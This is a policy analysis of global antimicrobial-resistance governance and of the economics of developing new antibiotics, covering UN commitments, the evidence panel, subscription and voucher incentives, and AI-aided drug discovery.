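At a ministerial conference in Muscat, Oman, in 2022, more than 40 countries endorsed cutting the antimicrobials used in farming by 30 to 50 percent by 2030. The Global Leaders Group, a panel of politicians and experts that campaigns on AMR, recommended the same range before the General Assembly met. The first draft of the 2024 declaration included a cut of at least 30 percent. In the final text, governments promised only to "strive to meaningfully reduce" the amount used.

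A 30 percent cut from the 2019 level would leave farm use in 2030 about 41 percent below the FAO-led projection, whereas a government can call almost any reduction meaningful.

Campaigners blamed large meat-producing countries and the livestock and animal-drug industries. The accusation is consistent with their interests, but delegations negotiated in private, so the drafts show only what changed, not who insisted on it. There were also reasonable objections to a single target for cutting farm use. Many countries had poor data on that use, which makes a percentage cut hard to check. Farmers in some poor countries have too few vets and medicines to treat sick animals, while countries such as Norway had little use left to cut. National targets could have allowed for these differences, but they would also have specified who had to make sacrifices. The target that governments did accept, for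 reducing deaths, does not specify this.

### Four agencies

Governments left most of the international work to the Quadripartite, whose members each cover one part of the problem. The reporting figures below come from WHO's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026).

| Body | Field | What countries report to it | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Human health | Resistance and drug use in people | 104 (2025) |
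| FAO | Food and farming | Resistance in animals and food | More than 50 |
| WOAH | Animal health | Drug use in animals | 157 |
| UNEP | Environment | No comparable system | – |

WHO, FAO and WOAH have worked together formally since 2010, but UNEP joined only in 2022. Before that, no agency in the partnership dealt mainly with pollution, although drug factories, hospitals and farms release antibiotics and resistant bacteria into rivers and soil. The environmental side of the work is still the weakest. Governments passed a resolution on the environmental side of AMR in December 2025, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) listed AMR among UNEP's new areas of work.

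A joint secretariat, hosted by WHO, organises the national self-assessment survey and prepares joint documents. It cannot give orders to the four agencies, each of which answers to its own member governments. A joint plan therefore has to go through four governing bodies. A country's health ministry may approve the plan at one while its farm ministry resists it at another.

The Global Leaders Group, chaired by Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, presses politicians to act. The Multi-Stakeholder Partnership Platform brings together companies, researchers, charities and officials. These two bodies also have no authority over governments.

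The agencies now have less money to carry out the declarations. The United States, long WHO's largest donor, announced in January 2025 that it would leave, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. The withdrawal also weakens WHO's influence, because one of the world's largest users of farm antibiotics no longer takes part in its decisions. Fletcher also mentions unresolved questions about who will lead the UN bodies responsible for AMR.

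### The evidence panel

According to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Independent Panel for Evidence for Action against AMR (IPEA)*, the temporary group set up after the 2016 meeting recommended a scientific panel in 2019, along with the Global Leaders Group and the partnership platform. The other two bodies were already at work when governments asked for the panel in the 2024 declaration.

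The panel's independence was disputed from the start because the agencies it would advise were also creating it. Health Policy Watch's *As Global Health Ministers Meet in Jeddah* reported that in late 2024 John-Arne Røttingen, head of the Wellcome Trust, a large research charity, said the panel must be able to "actually challenge the Quadripartite".

The agencies' first design for the AMR panel resembled the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which governments control the budget and approve the main findings. A plenary of governments would have approved the panel's work programme and elected six scientists from the agencies' nominees. In the Center for Global Development's *Comment to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on Antimicrobial Resistance*, nine researchers objected that nothing in this structure protected the scientists' independence. They also thought that six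 people were too few to cover medicine, farming, the environment and social science, and that the structure had too many layers of governance, with four. They wanted the panel to answer governments' questions but also to be free to start its own reports.

The next draft, in November 2025, dropped the plenary and had 30 experts, serving as individuals, make the decisions by consensus. They would meet twice a year. Governments could suggest topics and attend as observers.

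This satisfied much of the first complaint but led to another. The South Centre, a research body that developing countries run together, pointed out in *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2025) that governments now had the same standing as any other observer. Those that could not afford to send people to meetings would have the least say, although their patients suffer most from resistance. The South Centre also objected to giving each of the four agencies a seat on the expert committee, and wanted them to be observers instead. The agencies would already run the secretariat, which would draft the work programme and choose the first experts.

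Global Strategy Lab and ESCMID (2025), a Canadian research group and a European society of infection specialists, accepted that the new design protected scientific independence but warned that the panel might lack legitimacy and relevance to policy. A government that has approved a report finds it harder to dismiss the findings later, but it can also demand weaker wording before it approves. On AMR, weaker wording looks like the greater danger, given what happened to the farm target. The two groups propose that one of the panel's first products be national estimates of optimal antibiotic use. These would show which countries need to cut back and which need more of the drugs, and a country with a lot to cut would have a strong reason to block them.

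The panel launched in Abuja, Nigeria, on 7 December 2026, a year late. The agencies had planned to launch it on 10 December 2025 at the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi, but the event they held that day was only meant "to advance discussions", according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Science to inform Transformative Policies*. WHO had listed the panel among existing governance structures in May 2026, before it launched.

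Even then the panel had no experts. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that the agencies will choose 30 through an open call, weighing expertise, region, gender and field, and that candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. UNEP will host the secretariat in Nairobi. It expects to start setting up the secretariat in early 2027 and hopes the panel can hold its first full meeting that year.

The European Commission has pledged €2.5 million over three years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pledges €2.5m to global fight against deadly drug-resistant infections* (2026). That will pay for a small office and some meetings. Poirier (2026), in *The Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance*, counts lasting funding among the things the panel has to get right at the start. Global Strategy Lab and ESCMID proposed two-year assessments, followed by a summary report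 in time for the 2029 high-level meeting. Time is short, because if the experts first meet in late 2027, the assessments will run to the end of 2029.

### The plan for 2026 to 2036

In the 2024 declaration, governments also asked for a new global action plan. WOAH's 183 members adopted it on 21 May 2026, and WHO's members followed two days later. FAO and UNEP had not yet approved it at that point, according to WOAH (2026). The schedule gave their governing bodies until 2027 to do so.

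The new plan has six objectives, one more than the 2015 plan. The added objective covers governance, financing and accountability, the areas where most national plans had failed. The plan gives far more attention to pollution than before and puts preventing infections ahead of managing drug use. It also calls for governments to phase out growth promoters, starting with medically important antibiotics, but sets no date.

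The 2015 plan had no numerical targets. The new plan adopts the declaration's target of cutting deaths by 10 percent, but on farms it aims only to reduce antimicrobial use, leaving out the declaration's word "meaningfully". Yet its introduction cites an estimate that cutting livestock use by 30 percent within five years could add $120 billion to the world economy. Governments had removed a cut of that size from the declaration two years earlier.

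The plan runs until 2036, but its three headline aims, on deaths, farm use and pollution, are all for 2030. For the later years, it refers to medium- and longer-term priorities, which countries set according to their circumstances. Governments "are encouraged" to adopt their own measurable indicators. The plan also recommends independent monitoring and outside evaluation to back up the self-assessment survey. Both would be an improvement, but a government may decline them. The agencies are still working on a framework for measuring progress worldwide.

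Before the Assembly adopted the plan, governments argued over technology transfer, which means sharing patents, know-how and production methods so that other countries can make drugs and tests themselves. In such negotiations, poorer countries usually want a firm commitment because they depend on foreign suppliers. Countries with large drug industries usually insist that companies share technology only voluntarily and on agreed terms, because they fear that anything stronger would discourage investment. The text put to the Assembly calls for "the transfer of AMR-related technologies, respecting international and national rules". It does not require any transfer, but it also omits the word "voluntary". Both sides could accept it because it neither changes existing patent law nor settles the disagreement.

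WHO's *The World Health Assembly adopts updated Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026) calls the adoption a "major milestone". The updated plan changes little in the short run for governments that have already written national plans. The main practical gain would come from the outside evaluations, if enough countries volunteer for them.

### The Abuja meeting

Ministers meet about every two years between the UN meetings. Their fifth conference took place in Abuja from 6 to 8 December 2026, after long delays. Its main planned outcome was the Abuja Compact, another voluntary agreement. Fletcher reports that, under the October draft, governments would recommit to the 2024 goals and include AMR in their routine budgets. They would also strengthen surveillance, report more regularly to WHO, FAO and WOAH, and invest in research and regional manufacturing. Most of these promises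 had been made before, but the emphasis on routine budgets is sensible now that donors are withdrawing.

The organisers invited comments on the text "before it is signed". On the last day of the conference, Adebowale-Tambe (2026), in *AMR*, described its commitments on domestic financing and accountability. As of 8 December, it was unclear whether ministers had formally adopted the Compact or how many countries supported it.

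Few attendees came from abroad. The conference website, *5th Global Ministerial Conference on Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026), listed 1,861 registrations from 76 countries, of which 1,439 were from Nigeria, the host. Twenty countries had one registration each. The site listed nobody from Brazil, one of the largest users of farm antibiotics. The count may have been incomplete, though, because it also included nobody from Saudi Arabia, which had a confirmed speaker.

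In Abuja, Africa's public health agency said that only a third of the continent's national plans had cost estimates, a budget and monitoring, and that most African countries were not on track to meet the 2030 targets (allAfrica, 2026). WHO's director-general, Tedros Ghebreyesus, urged countries to pay for the commitments they had already made.

### Whether a treaty would do better

Some researchers think voluntary promises have reached their limit. Hoffman, Outterson and colleagues argue for a binding agreement in *An international legal framework to address antimicrobial resistance* (2015). They divide the problem into providing access to antibiotics, conserving the ones that work, and developing new ones. Progress on one can set back another. Poor countries have little reason to accept limits on use without better access, and rich countries may not pay for that access if others then waste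 the drugs. A treaty could tie these commitments together, so that each side gives up something in return for what it wants. It would also bind later governments and ministries other than health.

A treaty can set different limits for different countries. Rogers Van Katwyk, Hoffman and colleagues have looked to climate agreements for models. The Paris Agreement legally requires every country to set a target and report on it, but lets each country choose the target. An antibiotic treaty built this way would let a country with too little access plan to use more while a heavy user planned to use less. It would also make reporting compulsory, although a government could still choose an easy target.

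Hoffman, Baral, Rogers Van Katwyk and colleagues later published some of the best evidence against expecting much from treaties in general. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) reviewed 224 studies and found that treaties on trade and finance tended to work, while those in most other fields did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to make success more likely. This supports a treaty with penalties, but gives little support to one that merely turns the existing promises into law.

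Heinzel and Koenig-Archibugi took the opposing view in their study of national plans, arguing that penalties address the wrong problem. Fining a country that has no laboratory able to test for resistance will not give it one.

That reply is convincing for hospitals and clinics in poor countries, but less so for farms. Ending the legal sale of growth promoters requires a decision and some enforcement, not a national network of laboratories. Yet about a fifth of WOAH's members still report using them, a decade after promising to phase out the medically important ones. Brazil, a large exporter with a capable government, had nearly two years' notice of Europe's import rule, so lack of capacity is not a good explanation for every case.

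A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and governments that would not accept a 30 percent cut in antibiotic use on farms as a voluntary goal are unlikely to accept it with penalties attached. Trade rules are one way to put pressure on countries that refuse to join. The Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive by restricting trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Europe now puts similar pressure on meat exporters without a treaty. But trade pressure works only on countries that export, and it does not help clinics that lack diagnostic tests.

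A treaty that obliged rich countries to help pay would be more useful to those clinics, but the same governments that set the voluntary goal at $100 million would have to agree to it.

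## The failed market for new antibiotics

Limits on antibiotic use slow resistance but don't stop it, so doctors also need new drugs to replace the ones that fail. The same limits make new drugs harder to get, because a company that can't sell much of an antibiotic may never recover the cost of developing it. Wells, Nguyen and Harbarth report in *Novel insights from financial analysis of the failure to commercialise plazomicin* that most of the small companies behind antibiotics approved in the United States since 2010 went bankrupt or left their investors with a loss. Governments and charities have long paid for research, but they have found it much harder to agree on paying for a finished drug that doctors rarely use.

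### Why a new antibiotic earns little

Most patients take an antibiotic for a week or two and are cured, while a patient with diabetes or high blood pressure may take the same drug for decades. New antibiotics also compete with old ones, which still cure most infections and are cheap because their patents expired long ago. In 2019 a day's treatment with plazomicin, a new drug for resistant infections, cost $945 in the United States, compared with $56 for colistin and $22 to $45 for polymyxin B, two closely related older antibiotics.

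American payment rules favour cheaper antibiotics. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays a hospital a lump sum for a patient's stay, including any antibiotics, so the hospital bears the extra cost when a doctor prescribes an expensive one. Wells and colleagues quote a warning that a hospital could lose $10,000 on a single patient this way.

Stewardship then reduces the number of patients who receive a new antibiotic, because the better it works against resistant bacteria, the more reason hospitals have to hold it in reserve. In rich countries, few patients have infections that nothing else can treat. One estimate put the American market for new drugs against CRE, a group of gut bacteria that resist carbapenems, at $289 million a year, shared among several products. A drug's patent may also expire before resistance makes the drug essential, in which case generic manufacturers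 will get most of the sales.

An antibiotic held in reserve still has value because surgery and chemotherapy are safer when doctors have a drug for almost any infection that might follow. But a company earns money only when a patient takes its drug, so nobody pays it for the protection the drug provides in reserve.

### Paying by the course or by the year

Suppose a company spends $500 million developing an antibiotic, on average five years before approval. If its investors expect a return of 10 percent a year, the company owes them $805 million by the time it can start selling. Repaying that over ten years at the same rate takes $131 million a year. The company also has to make and distribute the drug. Wells and colleagues cite an estimate that an antibiotic needs about $350 million in revenue over the ten years after approval to break even, not counting repayments to investors or the cost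 of further trials. That adds $35 million a year, so the company needs $166 million a year.

If a company sells an antibiotic for $5,000 a course, close to the price of plazomicin, its revenue depends on how many patients take the drug. With a fixed yearly fee, the company receives the same amount regardless of how much the drug is used.

| Patients treated in a year | Revenue at $5,000 a course | Revenue from a fixed fee |
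|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $15 million | $166 million |
| 10,000 | $50 million | $166 million |
| 33,200 | $166 million | $166 million |

If only 3,000 patients need a new antibiotic, selling it by the course doesn't cover the cost of keeping it on the market. The company can break even only if doctors also prescribe it to 30,000 people who could have taken another drug, which would speed up resistance. If the company receives a fixed fee instead, it gains nothing from those extra prescriptions. Economists call this delinkage, because the payment doesn't depend on how much of the drug the company sells.

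The fee is high, at about $55,000 for each of the 3,000 patients, and is worth paying only if the drug's availability also has value for everyone else. The example also understates the fee the company would need, because it leaves out failed drugs. If the company had to develop two drugs at the same cost to get one approved, it would need $297 million a year.

Under delinkage, governments also have to decide how much a drug is worth before many patients have taken it. And because the company earns the same no matter how little it supplies, the contract must require it to meet demand.

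### Achaogen and plazomicin

Achaogen, a Californian company that raised its first money in 2004, spent 15 years developing plazomicin. Wells and colleagues used the company's public accounts to trace the $770 million it raised. Investors provided 71 percent, governments 26 percent and charities 3 percent. American biosecurity agencies paid for much of the early work. In July 2017 the company was worth more than $1 billion on the stock market, according to Fortune (2019).

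Achaogen had hoped to sell plazomicin for several kinds of severe CRE infection, but it could not find enough patients with these infections for its trial, and the FDA refused to approve that use. In June 2018 the agency approved the drug only for complicated urinary tract infections in adults with few or no other options, based on a trial showing that it worked about as well as existing treatment. Antibiotic developers often face this problem, because a drug's advantage is best shown in patients with the most resistant infections, and there are too few of them to fill a trial.

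Achaogen sold $0.8 million worth of plazomicin in 2018, or about 160 courses at its launch price of $4,955. In 2014 a financial analyst had forecast American sales of $63 million. In 2018 the company spent $103 million on research and development and another $71 million on administration and building a sales operation. The FDA attached ten conditions to its approval, including trials in children and five years of monitoring for resistance. An Achaogen executive later put the cost of such obligations, together with an automated test to show whether the drug would work, at $35 million for a single approved use.

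The company's cash fell from $145 million to $31 million during 2018. Its bank tightened the terms of a loan and blocked $25 million of the remaining money, and the company dismissed some of the sales staff it needed to find customers. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. Buyers paid $16 million for its assets, and the Indian company Cipla bought the rights to plazomicin everywhere except greater China for $4.65 million upfront.

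Some critics thought the market had worked properly, because Achaogen had not shown that its drug, plazomicin, was better than the alternatives. Plazomicin can damage the kidneys and hearing, and doctors have to check its level in the blood. It also faced stronger competition from other new antibiotics that had found buyers. CIDRAP's *Papers highlight challenges, solutions in developing antibiotics* (2019) gives estimated twelve-month sales of $92.7 million for ceftazidime-avibactam, an earlier CRE drug, and $7.9 million for meropenem-vaborbactam.

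Plazomicin's weaknesses help explain why it sold worse than its rivals, but not why so many other small antibiotic companies lost money. Melinta, which sold meropenem-vaborbactam, went bankrupt later in 2019. A company with a single product has no other profits to cover its expenses while hospitals spend months deciding whether to stock it. Achaogen's failure also made investors more reluctant to fund the remaining companies.

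### The large companies leave

In most areas of medicine, a large company buys a promising small one or licenses its drug, then covers the early losses with profits from other products. By 2018 many large companies had left the antibiotics business. AstraZeneca sold its late-stage antibiotics to Pfizer in 2016, and Novartis ended its antibiotic research in 2018. Small and medium-sized companies now develop about three-quarters of the antibiotics in late-stage trials, but they are the least able to pay for a launch.

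Large companies that stayed in the antibiotic market have also given up on individual drugs. In 2026 Merck said it would stop making and selling Recarbrio in the United States, seven years after the FDA approved it for infections with few other treatments. The infectious disease doctor Amesh Adalja describes the gap it leaves as "immediate but narrow" in CIDRAP's *Merck pulls antibiotic for multidrug-resistant infections from US market*. The gap matters most for some resistant *Pseudomonas* infections. Brad Spellberg, a hospital's chief medical officer, was less troubled because he thought Recarbrio barely differed from other available drugs.

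Spellberg's objection matters for any scheme that rewards new antibiotics. If governments pay for approval alone, they will encourage companies to develop more drugs that doctors don't need.

### What is in development

CIDRAP's *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics* cites WHO's latest count, in which the number of antibacterial products in clinical trials fell from 97 in 2023 to 90 in 2025. Fifty of the 90 were conventional antibiotics, and the rest included antibodies and bacteriophages, which are viruses that attack bacteria. According to ESCMID, WHO considered only 15 of the 90 innovative, and only 5 of them targeted the bacteria it ranks as most critical. WHO's criteria for innovation include whether bacteria resistant to existing drugs are likely to resist the new one too. Few of the products were pills or suited to children, so many would be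 hard to use outside hospitals.

The ninety products in development will yield far fewer medicines, because many will fail in trials. Large companies are also developing fewer products. Politico's *Number of drug candidates to fight superbugs shrinks significantly* (2026) reported a sharp decline over five years.

There have been some successes. In December 2025 the FDA approved two new kinds of oral antibiotic for gonorrhoea, gepotidacin and zoliflodacin, when few drugs still worked reliably against the disease. Gonorrhoea is common, so their makers have more potential customers than Achaogen had. The approvals are therefore less encouraging for a company working on rare hospital infections.

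### Grants and investment before approval

Push incentives pay for research in advance. CARB-X, a partnership based at Boston University, gives grants to companies in the early stages of developing antibiotics, vaccines and diagnostic tests. In November 2026 the Novo Nordisk Foundation promised it $60 million over four years (CARB-X, 2026). The grants CARB-X makes are typically much smaller, such as the $1.4 million it awarded Blacksmith Medicines in December to study an oral drug for resistant infections that cause diarrhoea.

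The Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, works on the later stages of drug development. It ran the main trial of zoliflodacin and received the right to supply the drug in most low- and middle-income countries. More than 20 large drug companies launched the AMR Action Fund in 2020. The fund planned to invest about $1 billion in small companies with antibiotics in trials, and aimed to bring two to four new drugs to patients by 2030. It lets large companies support research that many of them no longer do themselves.

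Funders who provide push money share the risk that a drug will fail and pay for work that private investors avoid. But Achaogen received more than $200 million from governments and charities, including a $2.4 million award from CARB-X of which it had drawn about half, and still failed within a year of its drug's approval. More grants alone would leave other companies in the same position.

### Britain's yearly fees

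Pull incentives reward a drug once it is approved. Britain's National Health Service was the first health system to pay fixed yearly fees for antibiotics based on their value to patients. In July 2022 it signed contracts for cefiderocol, from Shionogi, and ceftazidime-avibactam, from Pfizer. Each was worth up to £10 million a year for up to ten years, and about 1,700 patients a year would be eligible for the drugs, according to GeneOnline's *UK Launches World-First Program With Two Antimicrobial Drugs to Counter Superbugs*. At the maximum, the two contracts together would cost nearly £12,000 a year for each eligible patient.

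Both drugs were already on the market, so the pilot could show that the contracts worked but not that they would lead companies to develop new drugs. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* reports that the expanded scheme is open to more products and has a budget of £100 million a year. Experts now award each drug points for the strength of the evidence and its value to the NHS, instead of a full economic assessment. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* sets out what England pays for each score. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland decide their own amounts.

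| Share of the maximum score | Yearly fee in England |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | £20 million |
| 70–79% | £15 million |
| 60–69% | £10 million |
| 50–59% | £5 million |
| Below 50% | No contract |

A drug qualifies only if it works against bacteria on WHO's priority list. The company has to guarantee supply, meet factory pollution standards and stop tying sales staff's pay to antibiotic sales. Contracts last three years at first, and the NHS can extend them to a total of 15 years, until the drug loses its protection from competitors. The scoring partly addresses Spellberg's objection, because a drug that adds little gets a small fee or none. The NHS can also move a drug to another band or end its contract if its value changes. That protects taxpayers but gives investors less certainty than a promise of ten years' income.

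The scheme is well behind schedule. NHS England had said the process would take six to eight months from advertisement to signed contracts. It invited bids in August 2024 and planned for contracts to start in April 2026. In June 2026, awards were likely in November, with contracts starting in early 2027, according to a health minister's answer to Parliament (Hodgson, 2026, *Antimicrobials*). A government progress report published on 4 December still gave 2027 as the start date (Marshall, 2026, *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*). A delay this long can bankrupt a company with only a year of cash left.

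### Sweden and the PASTEUR Act

Sweden had the more modest aim of keeping existing drugs in stock. In a pilot that began in 2020, it guaranteed companies a minimum yearly income of 4 million kronor, or roughly $400,000, for each of five antibiotics. If hospital sales fell short, the state paid the difference. The guarantee can make it worthwhile to sell a drug in a small country, but it is far too little to pay for research. *Funding the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance*, a comparison of the British and Swedish pilots, treats the two countries as the forerunners in such incentives. Japan and Canada have also launched or proposed schemes.

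The United States would matter more because it is the largest drug market. Under the PASTEUR Act, the federal government would sign subscription contracts with companies that develop critically needed antibiotics and antifungal drugs. Earlier versions offered between $750 million and $3 billion for each drug. Members of Congress first introduced the bill in 2020 and reintroduced it in February 2026 with its main elements unchanged, according to the antibiotic development newsletter AMR.Solutions (2026). Congress had still not passed it by August 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development*.

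The bill has supporters in both parties, so its slow progress is probably due more to its cost than to objections in principle. Legislators who vote for it have to find the money now, while the benefit may come in ten or twenty years. It is also hard to organise a lobby of patients who will need drugs that don't exist yet.

### Europe's voucher

The European Union chose an incentive that needs no such vote on spending. It adopted a reform of its pharmaceutical laws on 25 November 2026, according to the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026). A company that develops a priority antimicrobial can receive a transferable exclusivity voucher, which gives a drug one more year of data exclusivity. During that year, generic drug makers can't use the original company's test results to get their versions approved. The company can use the voucher on another of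 its products or sell it to another company.

Suppose a heart drug brings in €400 million a year, and competition would cut that to €150 million. If a voucher delays competition by a year, health systems pay €250 million more for the same pills. If the antibiotic developer sold the voucher to the drug's maker for €175 million, the developer gets only that part of the extra spending, and the maker keeps the other €75 million without having developed an antibiotic. Any health systems or patients that cannot afford the drug wait a year longer for a cheap version. Wells and colleagues cite experts who object to vouchers for these reasons.

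The voucher's value also depends on the sales of an unrelated product, not on how useful the antibiotic is. The EU has limited the possible cost by barring companies from using a voucher on a product with yearly sales above €490 million in the preceding four years (Council of the European Union, 2025), but this cap also limits the reward.

The voucher pays a small company early, when it needs cash for the launch, but only once. Achaogen was spending more than $60 million a year by 2019, so a voucher worth €175 million might have kept it going for about three years. Establishing a new antibiotic can take up to ten years, as Wells and colleagues point out. According to Crowell's *The New EU "Pharma Package"*, the rules require the company to show that it can supply the drug and to disclose the financial support it has received, but the voucher does not provide a continuing income that depends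 on the company supplying the drug.

The best argument for the voucher is political, because its cost is spread across health budgets and no finance minister has to approve a large new payment. Rex (2025), a drug developer and newsletter writer who welcomed the deal, recalls an earlier idea that vouchers could be used temporarily until more permanent incentives were in place. The same reform lets EU members buy antibiotics together through voluntary multi-year subscriptions, and the German network behind the November statement soon asked its government to take part. The voucher rules apply as soon as the law enters into force, while most of the reform has a 24-month transition period, according to Hogan Lovells' *Transferable Exclusivity Voucher for priority antimicrobials under the EU Pharma Law Package*.

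### How much each country should pay

Paying for new antibiotics is a volunteer's dilemma, because patients in countries that contributed nothing can still benefit from them. No country of Britain's size can pay for these drugs alone.

Companies would need to be paid an estimated $220 million to $480 million a year for each drug, for ten years, to attract them, according to 2021 estimates. The G7 countries and the EU could share this in proportion to their economies. On 2024 figures, the shares would be roughly as follows.

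| Payer | Share | Yearly payment for each drug |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | $110–240 million |
| European Union | 33% | $73–160 million |
| Japan | 7% | $15–33 million |
| United Kingdom | 6% | $14–30 million |
| Canada | 4% | $8–18 million |

England's top fee of £20 million, or about $26 million, is within the range for the UK's fair share even before Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland add their payments. Its £5 million fee is about half the lowest fair share, though that fee is for drugs of limited value. A European voucher would fall short of the EU's share, which would be at least $730 million over ten years. Even if the voucher were worth a full year's sales of the largest eligible product, it would bring in a single €490 million.

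The largest gap is the United States' share. If it pays no fee, a company will get only half of what it needs, even if the other countries pay their full shares. American hospitals contribute something by buying new antibiotics at relatively high prices, but that income still depends on how much of the drugs they use. Britain went ahead with its fee anyway, partly because the fee also buys a guaranteed supply for its own patients, so the money isn't wasted if other countries stay out.

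### Drugs that poor countries cannot get

Public funding for a drug does not guarantee that patients can get it. American agencies put about $200 million into Achaogen, but its antibiotic, plazomicin, is still not widely available. Cipla withdrew its application to sell the drug in Europe because it judged the commercial prospects too poor, and India's regulator refused to waive a local trial. The first buyer of the Chinese rights had predicted sales of $313 million in 2022, but never launched the drug and passed the rights to another company. By early 2024, doctors in most countries could get plazomicin only by ordering it for a named patient.

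One argument against incentives that require only approval is that companies usually launch first in rich countries, where prices are higher but severe resistance is rarer. A subscription from those countries may leave a company with no reason to register its drug in places where more patients need it. The British eligibility rules cover factory pollution and carbon emissions but do not mention supply to poorer countries. Better care and access to antibiotics would also probably save far more lives than new drugs would.

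Still, withholding the incentives would not get existing drugs to anyone who lacks them, and new drugs might never be developed. Governments could instead make payment depend on wider access. A company might have to register its drug in countries where resistance is common, or license it to a group that can supply it cheaply and with some control over its use. GARDP got its rights to zoliflodacin through this kind of bargain, in return for running the trial. Governments that pay large yearly fees would have more to bargain with.

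### What AI-aided discovery changes

Machine learning has made the search for new antibiotics much faster. In 2020 the bioengineer James Collins and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested about 2,300 compounds on *E. coli* and used the results to train a model that predicts whether a molecule will stop bacterial growth. The model picked out halicin, originally a candidate for treating diabetes, from about 6,000 existing compounds. Halicin killed many resistant bacteria in the laboratory and cured infected mice. In 2023 researchers from MIT and McMaster University used a similar method to find abaucin, which acts against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a dangerous hospital bacterium, but has little effect on most other species.

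In 2025, Collins's group used generative AI to design molecules instead of choosing them from a library. The researchers considered more than 36 million possible compounds and made a small number of them. One worked against resistant gonorrhoea in mice and another against MRSA. These are real discoveries, but success in mice is an early step. Plazomicin entered human trials in 2009 and was approved nine years later, so a compound first described in 2025 would have had to move far faster to reach patients by the end of 2026.

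Cheaper discovery would not have saved a company like Achaogen. In the worked example, the company needed $166 million a year. If AI halved its development costs, it would need about $100 million. Even if AI eliminated those costs, including the cost of trials, the company would need $35 million a year to keep the drug on the market, and 3,000 patients would bring in only $15 million.

Some of the best discoveries may sell even less. A drug that kills only one species of bacteria, such as abaucin, causes less resistance, but a doctor can prescribe it only after a laboratory has identified the infection, and fewer patients will qualify.

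AI could still make the remedies more affordable. If development cost half as much, the same public money could pay for more drugs, and non-profit organisations could take on projects that now need investors. Companies with more candidates could also drop weak ones sooner and develop drugs that are clearly better than existing ones. Hospitals would have more reason to buy those drugs, but also to hold them in reserve.

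## Why some restraints held and others did not

Governments have often agreed to restrain antibiotic use but then failed to reduce it. When use did fall, the reduction often had little effect on resistance. The table compares seven attempts at restraint with one attempt to pay for new drugs.

| Attempt | Who bore the cost | Who gained | Who had to agree | Cheap substitute | Who checked | Legal force | Change in use | Change in resistance | Did it last? |
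|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing limits | Doctors, drug sellers | Hospitals, later patients | One hospital or health service | Often no drug needed | Specialists, health officials | Partial | Hospital courses 2 days shorter; 3% fewer items after English letters | Unclear | Letters still worked two years later |
| European growth-promoter bans | Farmers, drug makers | Patients | EU governments | Yes, including prescribed antibiotics | Governments; farm by farm in Denmark and the Netherlands | Binding | −54% in Denmark, 1994–2001; little at first across the EU | Down in animals and healthy people | Bans yes; EU sales up since 2022 |
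| American label changes | Drug makers, farmers | Patients | 26 companies | Same drugs, for prevention | FDA, labels only | Voluntary for companies, then binding on farmers | −33% in 2017 | Mixed | Labels yes; sales up 16% in 2024 |
| China's colistin ban | Colistin makers, farmers | Chinese patients | One ministry | Other growth promoters, until 2020 | National monitoring | Binding | Premix output −91% | 34% to 5% of pig samples | Mostly |
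| Farm use elsewhere and the EU import rule | Farmers abroad | Patients, European farmers | Each exporting government | Varies | European Commission, from documents | Only for exports to the EU | −5% per kilogram of animal, 2020–22; total likely to rise | Unknown | Rule began in September 2026 |
| WHO's 2015 plan | Public budgets | All countries | 194 governments | Varies | Governments themselves | None | Up to 5% lower where carried out | Not shown | 22% of countries report full funding and implementation |
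| UN declarations | Left open | All countries | 193 governments | Varies | Governments, UN agencies | None | None shown | None shown | Targets run to 2030 |
| Paying for new drugs | Taxpayers, investors | Future patients everywhere | A few rich governments | Old drugs, for most infections | Health services | Contracts only | Not the aim; products in trials fell from 97 to 90 | Not measured | First British contracts run up to ten years |

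### Agreement, use and resistance

A rough calculation shows how small an agreement's effect on patients can be. About 22 percent of countries say they have fully funded and carried out their national plans. The more favourable of the two studies of those plans found that antibiotic use was about 5 percent lower in countries that were implementing one. If these countries use an average amount of antibiotics, their plans would have lowered world use by about 1 percent. Singer estimates that a 10 percent cut would prevent 38,000 deaths a year, so a 1 percent cut would prevent about 4,000. If every country carried out its plan, the figure would be about 19,000, compared with the 1.14 million deaths that resistance directly causes each year.

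Using fewer antibiotics doesn't reliably reduce resistance. In *Interventions to reduce antimicrobial use in livestock*, Emdin, Strong and colleagues (2026) collected 40 evaluations of government policies on farm antibiotics. All 14 studies that measured use found a reduction. Of the 28 that measured resistance in animals, only half found a clear reduction. Most of the rest found that resistance fell for only some bacteria or drugs, and three found no change.

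The American label changes had this kind of mixed result. Tetracycline-resistant *E. coli* became less common on chicken and turkey meat, but tetracycline-resistant *Salmonella* became more common on chicken. In Quebec, dairy farmers bought 76 percent less of the antibiotics most important for treating people after the province restricted them in 2019, yet the share of farm *E. coli* resistant to several drugs fell only from 83 to 71 percent. After the FDA banned enrofloxacin in poultry farming, resistance to its class of antibiotics hardly changed in *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning. Emdin and colleagues suggest that these resistant strains may grow as well as susceptible ones, or better, which would allow them to persist after farmers stop using the drug.

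EconoTimes' *UK Food-Producing Animal Antibiotic Sales Rise 2%, Still 56% Below 2014* (2026) reports that in Britain, *E. coli* resistant to several drugs rose to 29 percent of the samples tested, although farm antibiotic sales per kilogram of animal were less than half their 2014 level.

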